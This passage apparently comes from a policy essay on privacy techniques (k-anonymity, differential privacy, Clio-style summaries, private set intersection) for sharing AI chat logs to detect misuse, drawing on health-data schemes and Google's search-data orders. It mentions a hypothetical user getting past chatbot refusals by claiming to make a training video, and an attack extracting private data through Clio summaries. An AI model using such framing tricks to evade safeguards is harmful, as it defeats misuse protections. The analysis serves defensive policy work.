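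Software has to find an identifying detail before it can remove it. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests whether language models can find names. A model could easily miss the surname Banks in a conversation about banks. Spelling mistakes, nicknames and mixtures of languages also make names harder to find.

A standard list of details to delete lets developers know when they have complied, and US health-privacy law offers such a list as one of its two ways to de-identify records. A list works less well for conversations than for forms, because nobody can predict every fact that might identify someone. Removing all the unusual facts would be safer, but it would often leave little worth reading.

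### k-anonymity by hand

Suppose a developer applies k-anonymity, with k set to 2, to six records of flagged users, and assumes that outsiders may know a user's age and town. The developer can replace exact ages with ranges and towns with larger areas until each record has the same age range and area as at least one other.

| User | Age | Town | Reason for the flag | Released age and area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
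| Pickering | 34 | Leeds | Bank impersonation | 30–39, West Yorkshire |
| B | 36 | Leeds | Fake invoices | 30–39, West Yorkshire |
| C | 38 | Bradford | Bank impersonation | 30–39, West Yorkshire |
| D | 52 | Hull | Romance fraud | 50–59, Hull |
| E | 57 | Hull | Romance fraud | 50–59, Hull |
| F | 81 | York | Altering a virus | Withheld |

The developer releases the last two columns. A neighbour who knows that Pickering is 34 and lives in Leeds cannot tell which of the first three records is his. But D and E are grouped together, and both their records give romance fraud as the reason for the flag, so anyone who knows that either of them is in the data learns why the developer flagged that person. A stricter rule could require several different reasons in each group, but then the developer would have to merge or withhold more records.

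No other user resembles F, so the developer withholds the record that a safety team would most want to see. The developer could instead put D, E and F into one group, "50 or over, Yorkshire". This keeps the virus request but loses some detail about D and E. Grouping doesn't protect F if his colleagues know what he has been researching, because they can identify him from the request, which appears in no other record.

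Hardly any two people write the same ten-message conversation, whereas many may type the same three-word search. Some searches are still rare, and the European method for sharing Google's search data has to deal with them. A developer can apply k-anonymity to the age, country and category attached to a chat, but applying it to the chat itself would mean reducing the text to something like "user asked for help with a message".

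### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to guess what outsiders know. It limits how much one person's data can change what a developer publishes. Let M be a procedure that produces a statistic with some random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes Pickering's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results S,

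Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε were zero, the results would be equally likely with or without Pickering's data, so they would reveal nothing about him, but they could not depend on anyone else's data either. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Pickering's conversation is in the dataset. After seeing the results, the observer can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 99% sure if it is 5. Readers therefore learn little about the strength of a company's protection if it advertises differential privacy without giving its ε.

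The developer can add random noise to a simple count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. If ε is 1 and each user counts only once, the published figure will be within three of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters when a developer reports 3,400 requests for bank-impersonation messages in a month.

The noise added to a published figure matters a great deal when the figure counts a single request to alter a virus. If a reader treated any figure above one-half as a warning, the noise would hide the request about 30% of the time, and would produce a false warning about 30% of the time when there was no request. A developer that reported on 1,000 types of dangerous request, none of which had occurred, would raise about 300 false alarms.

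Privacy losses also add up across reports. Someone whose data go into 12 monthly reports, each with an ε of 1, has a guarantee of only ε = 12 for the year, which is close to no guarantee. The developer can add more noise each month or publish less often, but either would make the reports less useful for spotting a new kind of fraud quickly.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, describes what groups of users are doing. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes its four main stages. A language model first extracts a feature of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software then groups similar conversations, a model summarizes each group, and another model checks the summaries for private information. Clio also filters out groups that are too small.

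In the first stage, Anthropic's instructions limit the model to two sentences and forbid names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. They also require it to be specific about harmful conversations, because a vague description would be useless for monitoring. Pickering's chat might become "The user wants a text message that imitates a bank's fraud alert". That description would then be grouped with thousands of others. A rival that received the group's summary would learn that this kind of fraud was common, but not that people were getting past a safeguard by mentioning a training video, unless enough of them used that trick to form a separate group.

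These protections depend on models following their instructions and on an auditor catching their mistakes, and neither is guaranteed. Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack that extracts private information through Clio's summaries, and *CanaryBench* (2026) offers a way to test such summaries for leaks. A minimum group size also does little to hide a user if an attacker has opened most of the other accounts in the group.

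*Urania* (2025) replaces these informal protections with differential privacy. It still uses a language model to extract keywords from conversations, but adds noise when grouping the conversations and when deciding which keywords are common enough to use. The privacy guarantee holds even if the model makes mistakes. Researchers are still working on the approach, as in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026).

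This protection also removes uncommon keywords. Suppose each user contributes one keyword, ε is 1, and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a keyword that only one person used. With Laplace noise, a keyword then needs a noisy count of about 14 before the system can publish it. The name of an unusual virus might not reach that count, though "bank alert" easily would.

### Why rare misuse disappears

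A safety team usually wants to find the few conversations that are unlike the rest. k-anonymity withholds or blurs them, differential privacy hides them in noise, and Clio filters them out if their groups are too small. If a published result changes noticeably because of one person's conversation, it reveals something about that conversation. A warning about a lone user is meant to reveal this kind of information, so better engineering can reduce the losses but cannot remove the conflict with privacy.

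Whether summaries and noisy counts reveal misuse depends more on its size than its seriousness. They could easily reveal a distillation campaign that used thousands of accounts, because a system that counts accounts would treat the organisation behind it as a large group. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it reported that the system had helped it find a network of automated accounts that produced spam. Summaries and counts are less likely to reveal a single scientist who asks how to make a virus spread more easily, although he could do far more harm.

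Pooling counts across developers helps a little. If five developers each have three users who try the same new jailbreak, none reaches a threshold of 14, but together they have 15. To count them together, someone must recognise that the 15 conversations involve the same jailbreak before any developer has published it. A clearinghouse could do this, but only if developers sent it descriptions that were too rare to publish.

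### Finding shared users without sharing lists

Private set intersection avoids the problem because it does not depend on hiding each person among many others. It lets two developers find which banned users they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Exchanging ordinary hashes would not protect phone numbers in this way, because there are only about a billion possible British mobile numbers and a rival could hash all of them in minutes, then look up every entry on the list.

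In one common method, each developer uses a secret number. Suppose the hash of Pickering's phone number is 4, and the developers agree to divide by 23 and keep only the remainders. The first developer raises 4 to its secret power, 3, which gives 64 and leaves a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to the second developer, which raises 18 to its own secret power, 5, and gets a remainder of 3.

The second developer also has Pickering on its list. It raises 4 to the power of 5, gets a remainder of 12, and sends that to the first developer. The first developer cubes 12 and also gets a remainder of 3, so the developers know they have a match. The results agree because multiplying the powers in either order gives 15. A different customer with a hash of 9 would end up as 6. Real systems use enormous numbers, which make it impractical to work out the secret powers. Neither developer can test guesses against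 the other's list on its own, because it knows only one of the two powers.

A variation reveals only the number of matches. Developers could use it to estimate how often banned users move between companies without giving a clearinghouse anybody's phone number. If the number were high enough to justify it, they could then reveal the matches and discuss only those users.

The method finds only exact matches, so Pickering could avoid it by buying a new SIM card and using a different bank card. A match also does not show whether either ban was justified. A dishonest developer could add millions of numbers to its list to find out which of its ordinary customers a rival had banned. The rules would have to limit the size of the lists and let an auditor check that each entry came from a real ban.

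### Sharing a few conversations

Developers cannot use private set intersection to tell each other about a new method of misuse. They have to describe the conversation or share part of it, and the practical way to protect privacy is to share very few conversations. OpenAI's proposal in the copyright case took this approach. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes to redact a conversation properly, redacting 1,200 would take 400 hours, while 20 million would take almost seven million hours.

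A careful reviewer can also change details instead of deleting them. Pickering's mother could become a brother with a broken leg, and the unpaid rent could become a car loan. Another developer could still follow the steps he used to get round the refusals, which a summary would probably leave out. However, rewriting gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and a reviewer who misunderstands the trick may remove the part that makes it work. The developer can check that the trick still works by running the rewritten conversation on its own model.

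Some of the chosen conversations will still come from innocent people. Someone would have to read each one before it left the company, and lawmakers would have to accept some risk that a recipient could identify the user.

The most serious cases are the hardest to anonymise by rewriting. When a scientist asks for help altering a virus, the organism, laboratory method and available equipment may make the request dangerous, and may also let a colleague recognise the scientist. Changing these details could make the warning to other developers useless or misleading. If so, the developer would have to send a vague warning, or treat the conversation as identifiable and let only a few named specialists read it.

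## Deciding where the data stays: lessons from health records

Medical records are at least as private as Rob Pickering's chat, and health systems have good reasons to pool them. Doctors at one hospital may treat a single baby whose blood sugar drops dangerously after a dose of a heart drug, and not suspect the drug. Someone who can search the records of many hospitals may find more cases. AI developers have much the same problem detecting misuse, and health systems have spent decades working out who should hold the data.

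Health systems have tried four arrangements for sharing data. A hospital can remove identifying details from its records and hand them over. It can keep the records and answer questions about them. It can let approved people read them inside a secure computer system. Or the law can require companies to report particular harms and leave all other records where they are.

### Handing over records without names

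HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, no longer restricts a medical record once the hospital has de-identified it. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to do this.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, account numbers and full-face photographs. It keeps only the year of any date and puts everyone aged 90 or over in one group. It deletes any location more specific than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The hospital must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

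These rules work well on tables. HHS cites an estimate that a birth year, gender and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, far fewer than the full birth date and ZIP code did in Sweeney's research.

They would work less well on Pickering's chat. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that work for them, so it generally doesn't protect what he tells a chatbot. If a sharing duty copied the Safe Harbor list, the developer could leave in the unpaid rent and the dialysis, and perhaps even the 212 phone numbers. The list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but the phone numbers in Pickering's spreadsheet belong to strangers.

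The "actual knowledge" condition is also weaker than it sounds. A hospital that knows a record describes the former president of the state university must remove that detail. But HHS says that knowing about re-identification studies does not count as actual knowledge. Under a similar rule, a developer that had read the research by Lermen and colleagues could still share its chats.

The other method, expert determination, suits chats better. A person with suitable statistical or scientific experience must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and must document the reasons. The expert has to consider who will receive the data, and a rival developer that also has Pickering as a customer poses a greater risk than a university. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology changes.

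HHS does not give a number for a "very small" risk. It once considered setting a maximum, such as 0.01, but decided that this was premature. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* found that the US still had no agreed threshold two decades later, and described the Safe Harbor rules as somewhat arbitrary.

### A limit of 0.09

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical trial reports that drug companies submit, and its guidance recommends keeping the risk of identifying a patient to 0.09, or 9%. If n patients look the same on everything an outsider might know, the outsider has a 1 in n chance of picking the right one. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* sets 1/n equal to 0.09, which gives n = 11.1.

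The limit therefore corresponds to groups of about 11, or k-anonymity with k set to 11. A group of 11 gives a risk of 9.09%, slightly above the limit, so a company that did not round would need groups of 12. The US Medicare agency similarly bars publishing figures that describe fewer than 11 patients, and *PrivMeSA* (2026) adopts this threshold for medical conversations between AI systems.

Companies have not always calculated the risk. Of the 29 reports EMA analysed on drugs that were neither generics nor treatments for rare diseases, only two used a numerical risk assessment, while 26 relied on a judgement such as "low". In 28 of the 29, the company only redacted details and did not make any of them vaguer. EMA has since revised its guidance, and its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) shows that the agency prefers risk assessment because this can preserve more useful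 data.

Counting similar people is harder in free text than in a table, but a company can try to identify the people in its own records before releasing them. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes having language models extract clues from a medical summary and rank the people who might fit. The resulting shortlist contains the real patient with a chosen level of confidence. If only three people are on the list, the hospital withholds the summary or removes more details. A developer could do the same with Pickering's chat and its own customer list, although a rival might have clues that the developer lacks.

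### How often attackers succeed

Limited older evidence suggests that proper de-identification helps a great deal. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 published attacks on health and other data, which identified 26% of records on average. Most of the attacks were small, and only two used data de-identified to an existing standard. One of those two involved health data, and it identified 0.013% of records. The reviewers thought there was too little evidence to say whether de-identification works.

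Language models have since made it easier to identify patients from doctors' notes. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a standard de-identification tool on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They then trained a model to guess six facts about each patient and visit, such as sex, borough and type of insurance, and picked a patient at random from those who matched the guesses. The best version of this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate for guessing the most common answers.

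That is far below EMA's 9%, but it is an average, and a few patients could still be very easy to find. The attack also used a small model of a type Google released in 2018, without searching the web or social media for more clues. On the other hand, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have.

The study's most worrying result for chats is that notes can still help predict where a patient lives after the identifiers are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 at predicting a patient's borough from the original notes and 0.78 from the de-identified ones. It scored 0.59 even from the diagnosis alone, so the details that make a note medically useful also carry information about the patient's location.

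In an earlier test, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, matched 9% of notes to the right person in a database of several thousand, even after the best of three tools had masked everything it recognised as identifying. They chose notes with many identifying details, so the figure probably overstates the risk for ordinary notes. Pickering's chat, with its uploaded spreadsheet, might be closer to their notes than to ordinary ones.

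The tools can also fail on unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes it had not trained on, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A developer would have to test its tool on its own users' chats. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that replaces identifiers with realistic substitutes, but does not claim that the output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

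Nobody can take back records after releasing them, and methods of re-identifying people will improve. HIPAA does not require the recipient of de-identified data to promise not to identify anyone. A duty to share interaction logs would need at least to prohibit recipients from identifying users, with penalties for violations.

### Sending questions to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids most of these problems when it studies the safety of drugs already on sale, because its Sentinel system leaves patients' records with the insurers and other organisations that hold them. By October 2025, Sentinel covered about 139 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel*.

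Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the system works. Each organisation first puts its records into a common format, so that a prescription or diagnosis looks the same everywhere. The centre then writes a program to answer the FDA's question and sends it to every organisation. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and returns a summary, and the centre combines the summaries for the FDA.

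The baby with low blood sugar was a real case. The child was taking nadolol, a heart drug of the type called beta-blockers, for a benign growth of blood vessels, and the FDA came across a published report of the case. The agency used Sentinel to find out how children were using beta-blockers and how often low blood sugar followed. It combined the results with published cases, side-effect reports and poisoning data, then approved a new warning for all beta-blockers that covers children and anyone else who cannot describe the symptoms.

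The FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies in those three years. The studies contributed to four drug label changes and one withdrawal, and in 17 of them the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. These figures come from the centre that runs Sentinel, and they do not show how many dangers the system missed.

Sentinel has been less productive when the FDA did not know what to look for. When the FDA has searched for unusual patterns across many possible side effects of a drug, it has mostly found effects already known from clinical trials. Two alerts led it to open inquiries into possible new dangers, and it closed both inquiries at the first stage.

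For chats, a clearinghouse could send every developer the same classifier and ask how many users had requested a bank's fraud alert after mentioning a training video. If one developer answered 400 and another 3, the first would know that its safeguards needed improvement, and no conversation would have left either company. But the question would reveal the trick, so it would need the same precautions as a shared attack prompt. An auditor would also have to check that developers ran the classifier honestly, since a high count could embarrass them.

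If Pickering split his project between companies, this design would not connect its three parts. According to Sentinel Initiative, a patient who changes health plans may have more than one identifier in the system. That matters little in a study of millions of people, but connecting one person's activity at different companies is a large part of the safety argument for sharing logs. Developers would need a separate way to find the users they share, such as private set intersection.

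Summaries also aren't always enough. When a Sentinel search linked a migraine drug to a group of brain conditions, the FDA looked at individual patients' medical histories and found little reason to blame the drug. For work with more detailed records, including free text, Sentinel chose partners partly for their ability to share raw data under an agreement. Chats are almost entirely free text, so developers might face the same pressure to let outsiders see the originals.

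England's OpenSAFELY adds more public scrutiny. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, and the platform runs the programs on the real records, which stay with the companies that already manage them for family doctors. The researchers see only results that staff have checked for identifying details. Within weeks of the first wave in 2020, they used the platform to examine the records of about 17 million adults and work out who was most likely to die of COVID-19.

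OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the programs that researchers run, so anyone can see what they asked. A similar log would help chatbot users trust a clearinghouse, but offenders could learn from it which behaviour to avoid. The clearinghouse could show each question to an auditor immediately and publish it after a delay.

### Reading records under a permit

Some questions require a person to read the records. The European Union's European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025, creates a system of permits for this. Most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029, and those for some types, such as genetic data, from March 2031.

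A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body and explain what data it needs and why. If the body grants a permit, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The applicant then works on the data in a secure computing environment and can take away results but not personal data. The body supplies anonymised data where possible and pseudonymised data where the work requires it, and the applicant may not try to identify anyone.

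The regulation allows purposes such as public health, policy-making, statistics and scientific research. It forbids using the data for advertising, setting insurance terms or developing harmful products. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although national law may let public bodies use those patients' records for some important purposes.

Under a similar scheme for chats, a few named specialists from a rival developer could read Pickering's conversation on the clearinghouse's computers but not copy it. This would suit cases like the virus request, which are hard to disguise. But lawmakers could not adopt the health rules unchanged, for several reasons.

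The allowed purposes are too broad, because research under the regulation can include developing products and training algorithms. A similar rule for interaction logs could let rivals use them to improve their chatbots. The opt-out would also be a problem, because fraudsters have more reason than most users to choose it. And an access body may take three months to decide on an application, by which time a jailbreak could have spread widely.

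A more basic mismatch is that the regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the person it describes. That makes sense for research into which treatments work, but a developer often wants data about a user like Pickering so that it can ban him. The rule would suit a duty to share logs for testing safeguards, while a duty to share them for investigating users would need different protections, including human review and a right of appeal.

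### Compulsory reports of harm

Drug companies must also report suspected side effects, even if no one has asked. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug generally has 15 days to tell the FDA. The company reports on one patient, without having to prove that the drug caused the reaction, and the hospital keeps the rest of its records.

These reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to ask about, and a large database can then show how common they are. The beta-blocker warning depended on both kinds of evidence. Reports alone are a poor guide to frequency because most cases never reach the regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors may not suspect the drug or have time to fill in a form, and companies can pass on only the reactions they hear about.

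An AI developer could have a similar duty to report confirmed serious misuse, or a new method of getting past its safeguards, to a clearinghouse that warned other developers. Under AI incident reporting laws, reports mostly go to governments instead. This duty would expose few users, but it would depend on what developers find. A company that never searched its logs for misuse would have nothing to report, and might look safer than one that searched carefully. The law would therefore have to require a minimum level of monitoring, or let an auditor search a sample of logs for missed cases.

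Even short reports can identify people. El Emam (2013) cites Health Canada's database of adverse drug events as a notable example of supposedly de-identified data that could still be used to identify individuals. A clearinghouse should not assume that it can publish its reports just because they leave out names.

### How care.data lost the public

A scheme can also fail without anyone identifying a patient. In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy information from family doctors' records into a central database and link it with hospital records. Patients could opt out, but NHS England explained the plan mainly in a leaflet posted to households in January 2014. The leaflet contained no opt-out form, and many people did not remember receiving it.

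Patients, doctors and privacy campaigners asked which companies would get the data and got no clear answer. Then newspapers reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied hospital records to a society of insurance actuaries. NHS England postponed the scheme, called care.data, in February 2014, and the government closed it in July 2016. Its supporters had a good case that linked records would improve care, but they tried to make it only after the leaflets had gone out.

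A duty to share chats would start from a weaker position than sharing health records, because most patients expect doctors to share some information with other doctors, while Pickering has no reason to expect OpenAI to share his conversations with Google. He may also see little benefit to himself. If developers announced the change in a long update to their terms of service, users could reasonably feel that the companies had hidden it. Users could also leave more easily than patients can, for example by switching to a model that runs on their own computers. Before any developer shared data, lawmakers would have to decide who could receive it and forbid uses such as advertising and insurance.

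### Where chats differ from medical records

Sentinel can count cases of low blood sugar because doctors and hospitals have already recorded them as diagnosis codes. The codes contain mistakes, but someone has at least examined the patient. In AI interaction logs, nobody has labelled misuse such as a user pretending to be making a training video. A classifier would have to label it, and even a good one would be unreliable for rare misuse.

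Suppose 50 of a developer's 10 million conversations in a month use Pickering's trick. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, the same false-alarm rate as the self-updating jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested. It would flag 45 real cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so the developer would report about 10,045 cases when there were only 50. If its staff read 200 of the flagged conversations, they would probably find about one real case. Counts from several developers would be worth comparing only if the misuse were common or the classifier were much more accurate.

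Offenders can change their wording once they learn what a classifier looks for, and they could open accounts to fill the logs with misleading conversations. Patients sometimes lie to their doctors, but rarely to defeat a safety study. The FDA can spend months on a study because a drug's side effects are usually the same a year later, but a clearinghouse that took that long might be counting a trick that attackers had already abandoned.

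It could still follow the FDA's practice of starting with a case and asking a question before opening anyone's records. The developer that caught Pickering would report the training-video trick within days, without naming him. The clearinghouse would send a question about it to the other developers, and each would read its own flagged conversations and fix its safeguards. Specialists from different companies could read a conversation together only with a permit, granted only if the summaries left a serious danger unexplained. The permit could cover that conversation alone and expire when the inquiry ended. Users could opt out of having their ordinary chats used in research, but not out of a report of serious misuse that a human reviewer had confirmed.

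## Learning from the orders that made Google share search data

A US court and the European Commission have ordered Google to give competitors detailed records of what its users search for and click on. They did this to help other search engines compete, not to improve safety. But they had to answer many of the questions that requiring AI developers to share logs would raise, including which records to share, who may have them, how to protect users and how much to charge.

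### The American order

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Google paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Most people keep the default, so these contracts sent searches to Google that might otherwise have gone to its rivals.

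A search engine learns from its users' searches. If most people who type "jaguar" click on the car maker, for example, it can put the car maker first. A rival with fewer users learns more slowly, gives worse results and finds it harder to attract more users. Mehta treated Google's extra data as partly the result of its illegal contracts, and in September 2025 he ordered the company to share some of it.

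The order requires Google to share two kinds of data. The first is a single copy of basic facts about the web pages in its index, such as their addresses and when Google last visited them. The second is the record of searches and clicks behind two of its ranking systems, called Glue and RankEmbed. Google does not have to share its advertising data or the ranking systems themselves.

To qualify, a competitor must have a plan to compete in search or search advertising, meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. An AI company could qualify if it planned to compete in search. Competitors pay only the marginal cost, which is what it costs Google to supply the data to one more company.

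The data also reveal a lot about Google's users. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* reports that the Federal Trade Commission told the court privacy was "critically important" given how much data the proposed order covered. Mehta left many details of the safeguards to the government and a technical committee.

Google appealed in January 2026, and in May it failed to get the data-sharing order suspended during the appeal. It has since asked the appeals court to overturn the whole monopoly ruling (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). If the court agreed, the data-sharing order would be overturned too. The government also appealed, because Mehta let Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)).

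Both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about what the order requires, and Google has told Mehta's court that the government is demanding measures that go beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). The European order is a more useful model because the Commission has specified the data, the privacy method and the price in much more detail.

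### Google's first European dataset

The European Union required Google to share search data without having to prove that the company had broken the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair terms, and to anonymise any personal data it includes.

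Google launched a dataset for rivals in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. The dataset included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This was a form of k-anonymity applied to the whole search, with k set to 30.

The rule removed almost everything that rivals wanted, because people word their searches in so many ways. Over 13 months, 80 to 90% of unique queries worldwide (counting each wording once) came from only one user each. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed most of the Commission's 300-page decision, reports that Google's thresholds removed 90 to 100% of unique queries. They removed only 30 to 40% of total search volume, because they kept common searches such as "weather", which small search engines already see plenty of.

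Only one company bought a licence, and only for a small sample. Privacy was one reason for the lack of interest, but the data were also four and a half months old on average, and a full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Google also excluded AI chatbots that search the web, which it did not consider search engines.

After two years of talks, the European Commission decided to write the rules itself. It published a draft in April 2026 and adopted the final version on 16 July. The table compares Google's old dataset with the new one, using figures from PPC Land and the Commission's page explaining the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

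| | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What many users must have typed | The whole search (30 users) | Each name, number and word in it (more than 50 users) |
| Unique queries that this rule removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Separate records, supplied daily |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
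| Most precise location | Country | Region, usually of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Web-searching chatbots | Excluded | Eligible |
| Basis of the price | What Google thinks the data are worth | What sharing costs Google, plus a limited return |

### The new method, step by step

Google must first remove everything that ties a search to an account or device, such as usernames and IP addresses. It removes the exact time of the search but keeps the day. If the user searched with a photograph, Google replaces it with a placeholder.

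Google then deletes searches that contain rare terms. Every month it makes a list of the names, addresses, numbers and single words that more than 50 signed-in users have used in searches over the past 13 months. The decision gives the example "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department". Software splits this into a full name, an address, a phone number and two ordinary words. If any of the five is not on the list, Google deletes the search.

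It also deletes unusually long searches. The limit for each language is the length that 95% of unique searches stayed below in 2025. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports that the limit in English is 58 characters.

For each remaining search, Google counts how many signed-in users searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If there are fewer than 1,000, it replaces the region with the country. If there are still fewer than 1,000, it deletes the search. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

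These groups protect users less than they seem to, because the 1,000 users share a language, a place and a type of device but may have typed different words. A search can pass every step even if only one person in Europe has ever made it. The Commission accepts this because rivals most need the rare searches.

Finally, Google groups some of a user's searches into sessions of at most three. It links two searches only if the user clicked on a suggestion or typed a new search that contained the previous one. A rival could see that someone who searched for "jaguar" then searched for "jaguar price", but not everything else that person searched for that evening.

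The method protects only the person who searches. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the Commission wants to hide the searcher's identity but not Mbappé's name. Recipients must therefore follow data-protection law when they handle the names that remain. Applied to shared chat logs, the same approach would protect Rob Pickering but not the 212 strangers in his spreadsheet.

The order also covers AI Mode, which lets people converse with Google's search engine, but Google shares only the first query of each session. The Commission considers the Gemini chatbot another way of using Google Search. However, it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks, so it has not yet ordered Google to share whole chatbot conversations.

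### Who gets the data, and on what terms

To receive Google's search data, a company must offer a search engine or a chatbot that searches the web. It needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and two years of providing search there, or over €50 million in investment if it is less than two years old. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data-protection risk.

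Before receiving the data, each company must pass an independent audit of its plans and safeguards. It faces another audit within six months and then one every year. It must keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete them within 13 months. It may not combine them with other records, pass them on or try to identify anyone.

Companies may use the data only to improve their search services. A chatbot developer could use it to help its system find better web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers. If the developer trains a search model on the data, it must first check that the model does not reproduce the data in a way that could expose users.

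The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the money Google invests in doing so. Google can add a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer is itself a very large company. Google had wanted to charge according to the data's value, but its highest estimate of that value exceeded $20 billion.

The low price makes the data affordable, but Google will earn almost nothing from sharing it and may lose customers to the companies it supplies. Google therefore has good reason to delay or make the data less useful, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary that generally welcomed the decision, points out. An AI developer required to share its logs would have similar reasons.

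### Google's two-hour test

Google objected to the April draft partly on privacy grounds. Foo reported that Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii had told Reuters that "our red team managed to re-identify users in less than two hours". Google also told Politico that it had linked searches to named people, including searches about sensitive matters such as pregnancy. Google did not publish the test, so Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* advised treating the claim with caution.

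The Commission replied that the two-hour figure excluded most of the work. Google had spent at least two months testing a week of Irish searches, using 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. Its testers also did not face the access controls or monitoring that would apply to a real recipient.

Both sides could be right. The attack may have taken months to prepare but only hours to carry out. If so, someone who copied the finished method might be able to identify people within hours.

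The Commission's more important objection was that Google had picked out especially revealing searches. Under the Commission's test, the risk is too high if an attacker has a good chance of finding a chosen person's searches or naming the person behind a random search, or if simple methods can identify large numbers of people. The Commission concluded that Google had shown none of these. Google had found about 2,400 searches containing a name and an exact address in a week of European data, but it counted them before rare terms were removed, and some of the addresses could have belonged to businesses.

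Two outside experts tested for the Commission whether they could work out which searches came from the same person, because reporters had identified an AOL user in 2006 by reading all her searches together. A language model sorted searches into 30,000 possible sessions, and the experts read the five that looked most sensitive. They found that many of the model's groupings were wrong and that none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Choosing the most sensitive sessions was sensible, but five out of 30,000 is a very small sample.

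Their other experiment gave more useful numbers. Among 1,000 searches, the chance of correctly linking those on a similar topic was as low as 10%, and linking unrelated ones was little better than guessing. Very similar searches were much easier to link. The experts' report put the success rate for these at 20% in a group of 5,000, but Google noticed that the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called the mistake a clerical error and said it did not affect the findings.

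Neither side was neutral, since the Commission was defending its own draft and Google stood to lose an advantage over its rivals. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties during the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several of the people and organisations that responded.

### What changed after April

The Commission strengthened several of the rules. It raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, limited sessions to three searches, and made locations and the timing of clicks less precise. It also added the separate computing environment, which makes it harder for a recipient to match Google's data with its own customer records.

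The rule on rare terms stayed much the same, although it had drawn the most serious independent criticism. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, an article by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon about the April draft, argued that the method checks each part of a search separately but doesn't check how many people made the whole search. For example, the search "My mother is on dialysis and I can't pay the rent" contains only common words, but perhaps only one person has ever typed it.

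Lison and colleagues preferred to apply k-anonymity to the complete record, including the words, place and device. They also questioned the choice of 50 users, since the European Medicines Agency's 0.09 limit corresponds to groups of about 11 patients. And they objected that the draft let Google choose the software that would look for names and addresses. The final decision requires Google to tell the Commission what software it plans to use, but includes no check of whether the whole search is unique.

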